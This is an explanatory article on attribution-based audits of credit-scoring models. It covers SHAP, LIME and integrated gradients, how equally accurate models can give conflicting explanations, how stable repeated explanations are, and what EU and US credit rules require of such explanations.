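# Equally accurate models with different reasons, and what attribution-based audits can certify

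## What an attribution-based audit is and what it may be asked to show

A feature attribution is a score for how much an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. An attribution-based audit relies on these scores to judge whether a model makes decisions for acceptable reasons. Such audits are common in lending. Suppose a lender has to show that its credit-scoring model does not rely on race. The model's inputs are an applicant's income, debts, job history and postcode. Leaving out race is not enough, because postcode can stand in for it wherever people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, so the auditor has to find out how the model uses postcode.

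The provider builds the model, and the auditor judges it. The provider may be the lender or a firm that sold the lender the model. The auditor may be a regulator, an outside company or the lender's own risk department. In a simple audit, the auditor computes an attribution for one refused applicant and gets, say, −12 points for income, −20 for debts, +3 for job history and −1 for postcode. If the postcode's score stays near zero for thousands of other applicants, the auditor concludes that postcode hardly matters to the model, and that race does not influence the model's decisions through postcode.

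That conclusion may well be right, but many models can be equally accurate on the same data and still give conflicting attributions, and a provider who wants to pass the audit can choose among them. How much this undermines the audit depends on how the attribution scores are produced and what the auditor set out to establish.

### How the scores come about

A feature's contribution is always measured against a baseline, the reference input or background data that stands in for the feature when it is treated as absent. Suppose a model adds one point for each $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $45,000. Income contributes +5 points if the baseline is the average applicant, who earns $40,000, and −10 points if it is the average approved applicant, who earns $55,000. Two auditors who use different baselines can therefore both be correct even when they report contributions with opposite signs.

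The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Computing it requires a differentiable model and, usually, access to the model's internals. For a toy model f = x1 × x2², the gradient at the input (1, 1) is 1 for x1 and 2 for x2. Gradients need no baseline, but they measure sensitivity at one point, not contribution. Suppose a credit score gains one point per $1,000 of income up to $60,000 and then stays flat. For someone earning $90,000, the gradient for income is zero, although income added 60 points to their score.

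Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, repair this. The method draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

For the $90,000 earner and a baseline of zero income, the slope is 1 for the first two thirds of the line and 0 for the rest. The average slope is therefore 2/3, and the attribution is 2/3 × 90 = 60 points, as it should be. For the toy model with baseline (0, 0), the method gives 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. These add up to 1, the difference between the output at (1, 1) and the output at the baseline. The sum rule is the requirement that attributions add up to this difference.

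SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) also obeys the sum rule, but gets there by a different route. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published it in 2017, building on the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for sharing out a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and background data supply the rest. With n features, the attribution of feature i is

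φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is a weight. If the features join one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i brings, over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

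In the toy model with baseline (0, 0), either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and the two together raise it to 1. The feature added second gets credit for the whole increase, and each feature is second in half of the orderings, so SHAP gives (1/2, 1/2). With 20 features there are over a million sets of features, so the software samples them or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, trace much of SHAP's appeal to two guarantees. One is the sum rule, and the other is consistency, which means that a feature's score cannot fall when the model changes to make that feature more important.

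LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is slightly older. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published it in 2016. It goes like this:

1. Take the applicant and make many altered copies, with a little more income here and a little less debt there.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight, larger the closer it lies to the real applicant.
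4. Fit a simple linear formula with few terms to the weighted results.
5. Read off the coefficients as the attribution.

Wang and colleagues describe these coefficients as approximate local marginal effects, meaning how the output changes with each feature in that neighbourhood. If the copies stay very close to the input, a smooth model's LIME scores are close to the gradient, so they are about (1, 2) for the toy model. A wider neighbourhood gives different scores, and in general LIME scores do not obey the sum rule.

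So a deterministic, fully known function of two inputs has at least three defensible attributions, and they differ on whether x2 matters more than x1. An auditor should therefore treat "the attribution" of a feature as the result of a particular method, settings and baseline.

LIME and SHAP are perturbation explainers, which alter an input many times and record how the model's output changes. They need no access to the model's internals, which makes them attractive to outside auditors. But because they alter inputs, much of what they measure is the model's response to off-data inputs, artificial cases that no real applicant resembles, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A provider can exploit this to make the explanations misleading. To judge a whole model, auditors usually average the absolute value of each feature's score over all applicants. Using absolute values keeps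 positive and negative scores from cancelling but loses the direction of the effect.

### Equally accurate models with different attributions

The name for the problem comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman brought it into statistics in 2001, for the observation that models of nearly the same accuracy may base their predictions on different features. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, give the definition now in general use. Let F be a class of models, say all decision trees up to a certain size, let L(f) be the loss of model f (a measure of its prediction error on the data), and let f₀ be the best model in the class. The Rashomon set is then

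R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε }

with ε a small tolerance that the analyst picks. If the best model gets 10% of applicants wrong and ε is one percentage point, every model in the class with an error of at most 11% is in. The set depends on the class, the data and the loss as well as on ε, so an auditor cannot speak of "the" equally accurate models without naming all of these. Listing the whole set is usually out of the question, and the methods for finding a useful part of it are a subject of their own.

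A very small example shows how far apart two members can be. Let x2 be an exact copy of x1 in every row of the data, and let both have mean 0. One can think of x1 as income on a standardised scale and of x2 as a neighbourhood index that happens to rise and fall with it exactly. Now take three models:

- A = x1
- B = x2
- C = (x1 + x2) / 2

On every real applicant x1 equals x2, so the three models give the same outputs and have the same errors and loss. If one is in the Rashomon set, so are the others, even at ε = 0. For an applicant at (2, 2), all three output 2, but their SHAP values are (2, 0) for A, (0, 2) for B and (1, 1) for C. A's output is 0 with no features known, 2 with x1 alone, 0 with x2 alone and 2 with both, so x1 adds 2 whether it is added first or second, and x2 adds nothing. An auditor who accepts income and objects to neighbourhood would pass A, fail B and find C debatable.

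Any model of the form w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 is equally accurate. With w = 3, the model is 3x1 − 2x2, the output at (2, 2) is still 2, and the SHAP values are (6, −4). If training does not penalise large weights, the attribution of the copied feature can be any number, positive or negative, with no loss of accuracy.

SHAP is correct that model A ignores x2 and model B ignores x1. The attributions conflict because the models behave differently on inputs that are not in the data, such as (2, −1), where A outputs 2, B outputs −1 and C outputs 0.5.

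It also depends on how absent features are filled in. The calculation above draws them from the background data without regard to the features already known. Some versions of SHAP instead use values that usually occur with the known ones. Then knowing x1 = 2 is enough to infer x2 = 2, the output is 2 once either feature is known, and all three models get (1, 1). The attributions now agree, but they no longer show which features each model uses, since x2 gets half the credit for model A's output even though model A does not use x2. Two competent auditors could therefore report (2, 0) and (1, 1) for the same model A.

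Training on more data often makes the explanations of different models more alike. Poiret and colleagues compared the SHAP values of well-performing models on five public datasets, including a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. Explanations varied a lot when the models had trained on fewer than 128 cases, and agreement between models improved as the samples grew. But more data cannot separate the effects of two identical features, because x1 equals x2 in every new row. Real features are seldom exact copies, but strongly correlated ones create nearly the same problem. In simulations where Wang and colleagues knew the true relationships, correlation between features was the main property of the data that made explanations less accurate.

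### Four claims an audit may have to support

People ask attribution-based audits to support quite different statements, and the twin models bear on them differently.

An output claim is about what the model outputs on real inputs. The lender might say: "Among last year's applicants with similar incomes and debts, the model approved Black and white applicants at rates within two percentage points of each other." The auditor can run the model on those applications and count. Attributions add nothing to this, and the twins all pass or all fail together. (Equally accurate models do sometimes differ on individual applicants, but the auditor has only to run the one that the lender uses.)

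A dependence claim describes how the output would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed fixed. An example is "If this applicant's postcode were different and her income and debts the same, her score would not move," which is true of A and false of B. Attributions are evidence about such a claim, but a direct test, in which the auditor changes the postcode and reruns the model, is better evidence. The existence of B is no reason to doubt a correct finding about A, but multiplicity limits that finding to A. If the lender retrains next quarter and gets something like B, accuracy on incoming applications will look the same, but the old certificate will not apply to the new model.

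Multiplicity directly challenges training claims, which are about what models trained in a given way on given data rely on. An example is "Models trained by our procedure on these loan records rely on income and not on postcode." If the records alone are supposed to support this claim, B is enough to refute it. A training claim can still hold if something in the procedure breaks the tie. A linear regression that penalises the sum of squared weights will always produce C, because an even split makes that sum smallest. A decision tree given two identical columns may use whichever comes first in the file. Any training claim that holds in these cases is true because of the penalty or the column order, which is probably not what the lender wanted to convey.

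The most ambitious is the reason claim, that the model acts for an acceptable reason and will go on doing so in new situations. An example is "The model refuses people because they are unlikely to repay, and it will keep doing so when we start lending in another region." In the new region, the neighbourhood index may no longer track income, and then A and B will treat people differently. Their past accuracy doesn't distinguish them, so multiplicity undercuts the natural argument that if a model predicts well, it must have learned the right thing. The reason claim could still be true, and a direct test on applicants with mismatched features would distinguish A from B at once. Such a test is easy with two features, but with several hundred, an auditor can try only a small part of the combinations and has to guess which ones will occur in the future. No measurement can determine whether the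 reason is acceptable, because somebody has to decide whether a lender may use neighbourhood at all.

Another common mistake is to treat attribution scores as evidence for claims about the world, such as "people from this postcode repay less often". All four claims above are about models. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% read the scores as evidence of relationships in the data. A lender makes the same mistake when it defends its use of postcode by pointing to the postcode's large attribution, which shows only that this model uses postcode. Determining whether postcode predicts repayment once income is known requires the loan records, and with twin features even those are not enough.

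### What the law asks for

Legal duties to explain do not use this vocabulary, and it takes some interpretation to work out which claim they call for.

The EU's AI Act puts one duty on the provider of an AI system and another on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment, must draw up technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* text lists its contents. Under point 2(b) the provider must describe the system's "general logic", give reasons for the main design decisions, state what the system optimises for, and explain the "relevance of the different parameters". Under point 2(e) the provider must also assess the technical measures that help deployers interpret the outputs. In machine learning, "parameters" usually means a model's internal weights, but an official might well read it as the factors that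 go into a decision. On that reading, the provider must make something like a dependence claim.

The European Commission's *Article 86* text sets out the deployer's duty. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III to the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Neither text names SHAP, LIME or any other method.

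The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change the wording of either provision. It does allow small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", to file the Annex IV information on a simplified form. It also postpones the duty to document systems in the Annex III list until 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that this includes credit assessment. Systems already on the market by that date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

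It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is outside the postponed chapter, and the unofficial *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists its start date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only where a high-risk system is involved, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed until December 2027. The amendment contains no explanation of how a refused borrower could use the right before then.

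In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) says that an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion, and that a filing has value only if another analyst with the same system and tool would file something compatible. The two reports on model A, (2, 0) and (1, 1), would not meet this standard unless the filing fixed the convention in advance.

The American duty is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender who refuses credit must give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes the central requirement that the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". According to the official interpretations the circular cites, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored,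 and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The circular applied all this to complex algorithms. It also cautioned that explanations from methods like SHAP and LIME approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to validate the approximation. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal left the statute and the regulation in place.

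Reasons that are accurate in this sense can still be quite arbitrary. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant at (−2, −2), whom all three twin models score at −2. An accurate notice cites income if the lender uses model A, the neighbourhood if it uses B, and both if it uses C. The applicant's file, the refusal and the model's accuracy are the same in all three cases. A lender that wants to avoid citing the neighbourhood can therefore choose A and still comply fully.

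CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau's page on Regulation B, reports that a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that hit a protected group disproportionately. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and lists three major changes, none of them to the notice of reasons. A claim that approval rates differ between racial groups is an output claim, which anyone with the data can check, but on the bureau's current reading such a gap is no longer enough for liability under the Act. A dispute over race in a lender's model therefore depends more on whether the model used race or a stand-in for it. To show that it did, an auditor needs at least a dependence claim, and often a reason claim.

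## Computing attributions and checking that they repeat

As long as nobody retrains the lender's model, it gives the same applicant the same credit score every time. Her attributions can still change if the auditor uses a different baseline or explainer, or if the software draws different random samples.

### Changing the baseline

The function f = x1 × x2 at the input (1, 1) shows the effect. With the baseline (0, 0), SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5), as it did for x1 × x2². With the baseline (1, 0), x1 already has its final value, so only adding x2 changes the output, from 0 to 1, and the attributions are (0, 1). Integrated gradients matches SHAP for both baselines.

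A feature gets an attribution of exactly zero if its baseline value equals the applicant's, however heavily the model uses it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests using this to limit an explanation to things the applicant can change, for example by setting the baseline's age to her own. An auditor investigating postcode has to use a baseline from a different postcode, because otherwise every model would seem to ignore postcode.

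Auditors mostly use many baselines at once, usually rows from the training data. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) shows that the result is the average of the single-baseline attributions. If half the background rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 0), the attributions of f at (1, 1) are (0.25, 0.75). If the software draws 100 rows at random from a large dataset with that split, most draws will contain between 40 and 60 rows of each kind, so x1's attribution will usually be between 0.2 and 0.3.

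Attributions also depend on whether the software draws whole rows or fills in each feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine data in which half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Drawing whole rows gives an average output of 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features at (1, 1). Filling in each feature separately produces (1, 0) or (0, 1) half the time, though neither occurs in the data. The average output then falls to 0.25, which leaves 0.75 to divide. Neither procedure is a mistake. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a survey, lists all-zero baselines, feature averages and random draws among those in use, and says the criteria for choosing can be unclear.

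### Why SHAP values are estimates

Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation because n features form 2ⁿ subsets. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the German credit data with 16 features and 790 training rows. Explaining one applicant exactly, with all those rows as background, would take 2¹⁶ × 790, or about 52 million, model calls.

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, uses a random sample of the background rows and, if there are many features, a random sample of the feature sets. It then recovers the scores with a weighted regression. With 100 rows and 1,024 sets, this reduces the number of model calls to about 100,000. Because the sampling is random, a second run gives somewhat different scores. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids part of this problem. It computes exact values quickly (Sarpong and Commey, 2026,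 *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), but it needs the trees themselves, which an outside auditor may not have.

Attribution scores can be useless when they are computed from too few samples. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 small neural networks on breast cancer data with 30 features and explained each case ten times. With 25 samples, the default for KernelSHAP in the software library they used, two runs on the same case lay about 83,000 apart on average, for an output that can only vary between 0 and 1. The gap fell to 0.45 with 50 samples and 0.21 with 125. The 25-sample runs probably differed so much because 25 samples can't determine 30 unknown scores. Across their experiments, some models needed up to twelve times as many samples as others to produce stable scores, so a sample size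 that works for one model may be too small for its replacement.

### Running the same explanation five times

Hwang and colleagues set out to measure how much explanations vary at realistic sample sizes. They controlled two random seeds separately. The model seed governs training, and the explainer seed governs which background rows SHAP draws. Varying the explainer seed with the model frozen isolates the explainer's share of the variation. (Retraining moved explanations more on their two small datasets, with some exceptions, and rerunning the explainer moved them more on the two large ones.)

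The datasets were German Credit, a diabetes dataset of 392 patients, 45,960 census records from Virginia and 45,000 borrowers from the credit-scoring competition Give Me Some Credit. The models were decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (boosted trees) and two kinds of neural network, including FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. The team used 100 background rows, as the official SHAP tutorials often do, and ran each explanation five times, which gives ten pairs of runs per person. One run over the 9,000 test borrowers took about 24 hours on a single data-centre GPU, or roughly ten seconds per borrower.

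How much two runs differ depends on the measure. Suppose they give one applicant these scores:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| Debts | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| Job history | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| Postcode | 0.054 | 0.059 |

The simplest measure is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two lists of scores. Here it is only 0.007, even though postcode has moved from last place to first.

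Top-k overlap measures how many features two top-k sets share, regardless of their order. Hwang and colleagues use the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of features in either set that are in both. The top three here are income, debts and job history in run 1, and postcode, debts and income in run 2. Two features are in both sets and four are in at least one, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

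Rank-biased overlap does take order into account. At each depth ℓ, let A(ℓ) be the share of the top ℓ features that the two lists have in common. With d features and p = 1 − 1/d, the overlap is

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pˡ⁻¹ A(ℓ) + pᵈ, with the sum over ℓ from 1 to d

where the exponent of p in the sum is ℓ − 1. Early places count most, both because their weights are larger and because a feature near the top is included at every later depth. In the example, A is 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, p is 3/4, and the overlap comes to 0.61. Identical rankings would score 1.

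None of these numbers tells an auditor how much disagreement is a lot, so the team built random reference models. For distance, they imagine two unrelated runs that each split a total score of 0.4 at random, with 60–80% going on average to the top third of the features. This is a Dirichlet model, and the expected squared distance has a closed form:

2T² / (κ + 1) × [ 1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r) ]

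Here T is the total, ρ is the share of the top group, r is the size of that group, and κ measures how tightly the splits cluster around their average. The reference model for rankings is a Mallows model, which starts from one shared ranking and shuffles it. A ranking with m pairs out of order has probability proportional to qᵐ, with q between 0.3 and 0.5. The threshold is the lowest value that each reference model yields over a range of settings.

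By distance, almost nothing exceeded the threshold: the rate rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The rankings of the FT-Transformer's explanations were much less stable:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top threes | Pairs with different leading features | People with more than one leading feature in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
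| Census income | 24% | not given | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The contrast between 0% and 49% is partly due to the thresholds. With ten features, as in Give Me Some Credit, the formula puts the distance threshold at about 0.125. The average distance between an ordinary run and one that used the full background was only 0.006 to 0.010, so hardly anything could exceed the threshold. The top-three threshold is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. The figures for the leading feature are stronger evidence because they don't depend on any threshold. Two-thirds of the borrowers in the last row would have got a different "main reason" in at least one of the five runs.

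Hwang and colleagues think near-ties are a likely cause, since a small change can reorder features whose scores are close together. Near-ties would also account for the variation in explanations of confident predictions. The researchers compared people whose predicted probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 with people between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations generally varied more for the uncertain group, but on Give Me Some Credit they sometimes varied more for the confident group. Only 6.7% of borrowers in that dataset had serious trouble repaying. If a model puts someone's risk at 3% against an average of 7%, the sum rule makes the scores add up to a net difference of only four percentage points, and ten small scores may lie close together.

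One German Credit applicant had a predicted 94% chance of being a bad risk. Over five runs, no feature made the top three more than three times, and the rank of "number of existing credits" varied from 2nd to 11th. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Attributions repeat more consistently with a larger background dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of top-three feature lists that differed fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. Using every training row removed the variation on the diabetes data, but 9–13% of the lists still differed for the neural networks on German Credit because KernelSHAP still had to sample the feature sets. Choosing the rows more cleverly helped less. With Compress Then Explain, which picks 100 rows to represent the whole dataset, the leading feature still differed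 in 32% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit.

Replacing the random rows with 100 cluster centres made the runs agree closely with each other, but on different answers from those the full background gave. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background top three in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. The cluster centres are in effect another baseline, so a repeatable result may not answer the question the auditor meant to ask.

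### When explainers disagree

More computation can reduce sampling noise, but it can't remove the differences between explainers. Integrated gradients and SHAP gave different scores for x1 × x2², even though both sets of scores were exact.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named and measured the problem of explainers disagreeing about the same prediction in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they had often seen such disagreement. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign, and 24 of them thought the raw scores of different explainers were not comparable. The team used these answers to derive six measures of agreement. Four give the share of top-k features that match in membership, in rank, in sign, or in both rank and sign. The other two compare how explainers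 order a set of features chosen by the user, one by rank correlation and the other pair by pair.

They then applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to several models. On the COMPAS data, which describe criminal defendants with seven features, they could compute KernelSHAP exactly, and they raised the sample sizes of the other methods until the scores settled, so the disagreement between methods is mostly not noise. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top words. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single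 pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Practitioners have no good way to settle these conflicts. The team showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants often gave reasons unrelated to the case, such as a method's theory or how recent it was, or said that one explanation fitted their intuition. Fourteen had met such conflicts in their own work. Of those, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. An auditor who picks the explanation that fits their intuition learns little from the model.

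Later measurements gave similar results. Müller and colleagues ranked ten pairs of explainers by how closely they agreed, for each of up to 100 models per dataset, and found no order that held across datasets and measures. Experience with one model is therefore a poor guide to which explainers will agree on the next. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME on a credit model with 17 inputs and found that their top 10 features had 8 in common, where two random top tens would share about six. The order of the features matched only weakly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.43 that was not statistically significant.

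Sarpong and Commey suggest treating a disagreement between two explainers as real only if it remains after a sequence of checks. The auditor first confirms that both explainers score the same output over the same features, then compares their baselines and how they treat absent features, and finally measures each one's sampling error against a larger run. Many pairs will fail the second check. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP, for example, measure different quantities and need not agree.

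### What to fix before looking at the results

An auditor who chooses settings after seeing the scores can unintentionally select whichever explanation looks most reasonable, and a provider can do the same on purpose. Most of the choices below are on the ten-item reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose. The compute requirements are for KernelSHAP.

| Choice | What to record | Cost |
|---|---|---|
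| Output | Probability, log-odds or decision | None |
| Feature coding | Bins, categories and groupings | None, but another coding needs a new run |
| Baseline | The background rows and how absent features are filled in | A second baseline doubles the computing |
| Background size | Number of rows | Grows in proportion: 1,600 rows cost 16 times as much as 100 |
| Feature sets | All of them, or how many sampled | Using all doubles with every added feature |
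| Explainer | Name, software version and settings | Each extra explainer needs its own runs |
| Repeats | Number of runs and their seeds | Five runs cost five times as much as one |
| Measure | Leading feature, top-k overlap or distance, with a threshold | None |

Attributions can change with how features are coded, which is easy to overlook. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, an earlier paper from partly the same team, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with 12 age bands. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, and they report that falls of three to five places were frequent when age had originally ranked first.

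Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found smaller changes. Patel explained a frozen random forest's predictions for 120 people and compared the effect of six ways of banding age with the variation from rerunning the explainer. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than this variation under all six, and LIME's under only two. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run. But the feature rankings barely changed, and the typical person kept the same top three features. The two studies used different models and data, so an auditor can't assume in advance whether banding is harmless. Patel also shows that, for KernelSHAP, banding is equivalent to giving the unchanged model rounded ages, so part of the shift comes from the model responding to different inputs.

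Patel wrote every setting, measure, threshold and seed into a configuration file before examining the final results. An auditor could do the same at no cost, but repeating the explanations costs money for computing time. At the speed of the Give Me Some Credit runs, explaining 500 applicants five times each takes about seven hours with 100 background rows, and more than four days with 1,600 if the time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

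Recording a single seed would save that money, but another seed might put a different feature first. Two auditors who use the same seed will get identical numbers, and so meet Mahale's standard of compatible filings, without detecting this. Even five runs are not many. A feature that would lead in 80% of all possible runs has about a one-in-three chance of leading in all five, and so of looking perfectly stable. Twenty runs reduce that chance to about 1% but cost four times as much.

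## Comparing the explanations of equally accurate models

Rerunning an explainer on a frozen model measures how much the explanation depends on the explainer. To measure how much it depends on the model, an auditor keeps the baseline, the explainer and its settings fixed and explains many models that predict about equally well. The auditor first has to collect those models, and every way of collecting them leaves some out.

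### Collecting the models

Small decision trees are a rare case in which an auditor can list the whole Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) does this with an algorithm named TreeFARMS. Ten yes-or-no features and a depth of at most four already allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees, which is too many to check one by one, so TreeFARMS discards most of them in bulk.

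A tree's score is its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf (an endpoint where the tree makes a prediction). TreeFARMS keeps every tree whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best one. Suppose the best score is 0.300, ε is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, so the limit is 0.306. The algorithm builds trees in stages. Suppose it reaches a partial tree with five leaves, some of them final. If the final leaves alone misclassify 26% of all applicants, the score cannot fall below 0.26 + 0.05 = 0.31, even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes. The algorithm therefore drops this partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. It can drop even more when applicants with identical features had different outcomes, because any tree must misclassify some of them.

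The remaining set can still be enormous. On the COMPAS data, with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf and ε at 15%, it has about 10¹² trees. TreeFARMS stores them compactly by grouping subtrees with the same score, and an auditor can then draw trees at random with equal probability. However, the set is complete only for its own class of models. It excludes larger trees, trees that split income at a cut-off not among the yes-or-no features, and every other kind of model.

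For most other model classes, the auditor has to sample models. The simplest way is to retrain the same kind of model many times with different random seeds and keep those within ε of the best. This finds only the models that the training procedure tends to produce. A linear regression that penalises squared weights gives model C from the twin example every time, so retraining it would never reveal A or B.

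Dropout sampling takes less computation. It starts from one trained network, switches off randomly chosen units, and keeps each altered network whose loss is still within the tolerance. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, list it among the methods that give up completeness to handle larger models. Every sampled network is the original with some units switched off, so the sampled networks probably use the features much as the original does.

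The ε-subgradient method, from *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024), adds a layer before the model to multiply each feature by an adjustable factor. It changes the factors, one feature at a time, until the loss reaches the limit, and counts each setting along the way as another model. The method needs no retraining, works on a black box and produces only models inside the set. But if the starting model is A = x1, rescaling can only give multiples of x1. The method cannot find B, because no factor on x2 can make a model use a feature it ignores.

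Li and colleagues compared five ways of collecting equally accurate models on several datasets, including COMPAS and a credit-risk dataset from the scoring company FICO. They measured a feature's importance by how much the loss rises when the feature's values are shuffled, then added up the gaps between the highest and lowest importance that each method found. TreeFARMS found the widest range for single features, and Li and colleagues' own method came second. Most networks trained from random starting weights fell outside the set of equally accurate models. Those that qualified covered only part of the range for sex and age on COMPAS, as did networks made by perturbing a trained network's weights. Sampling more models did not reliably widen the range, so an auditor can't judge coverage by the size of the sample.

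### The lowest and highest reliance on a feature

An auditor who cares about one feature may not need a list of models at all. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, look directly for the good models that rely on the feature least and most. They define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio of losses:

MR(f) = (loss of f after shuffling the feature) / (loss of f)

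Shuffling gives each applicant the value of some other applicant, so the feature keeps its distribution but no longer carries information about the outcome. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that its loss doubles. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the Rashomon set:

MCR(ε) = [ min MR(f), max MR(f) ], over all f in R(ε)

If the lower end is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the upper end is close to 1, none relies on it much.

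The twin features show what an uninformative range looks like. Let the outcome be y = x1 + noise, where x1 has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, and let x2 again be an exact copy of x1. Take all models w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 with w between 0 and 1, and use squared error as the loss. On real data every one of these models predicts x1, so the error is just the noise and the loss is 0.5. Now shuffle x1, so that each applicant gets a stranger's value x1′ and keeps their own x2. The error becomes

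x1 + noise − w·x1′ − (1 − w)·x1 = w(x1 − x1′) + noise

The difference between two unrelated values has variance 2, so the loss is 0.5 + 2w² and the ratio is 1 + 4w². The ratio is 1 for model B (w = 0), 2 for model C (w = 1/2) and 5 for model A (w = 1). The range for x1 is therefore 1 to 5, and by symmetry so is the range for x2. Without the limit on w, the ratio would have no upper limit. For example, 3x1 − 2x2 has a ratio of 37.

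Fisher and colleagues also allow for shuffling several features as a group, which is more useful here. If each applicant gets the values of both income and its twin from the same other applicant, every model predicts x1′, the loss is 2.5 and the ratio is exactly 5, whatever the weights. So all good models of this kind need income or its twin, though not all of them need income itself.

The minimum and maximum are hard to compute. For linear models and a flexible family known as kernel models, Fisher and colleagues give a procedure for computing bounds that contain the range in the sample, though the bounds may be too wide. They left the problem open for neural networks. The range also doesn't show how common the extreme models are. And the model that relies least on postcode may not be the one that relies least on job history, so a lender may find no single model that relies little on both.

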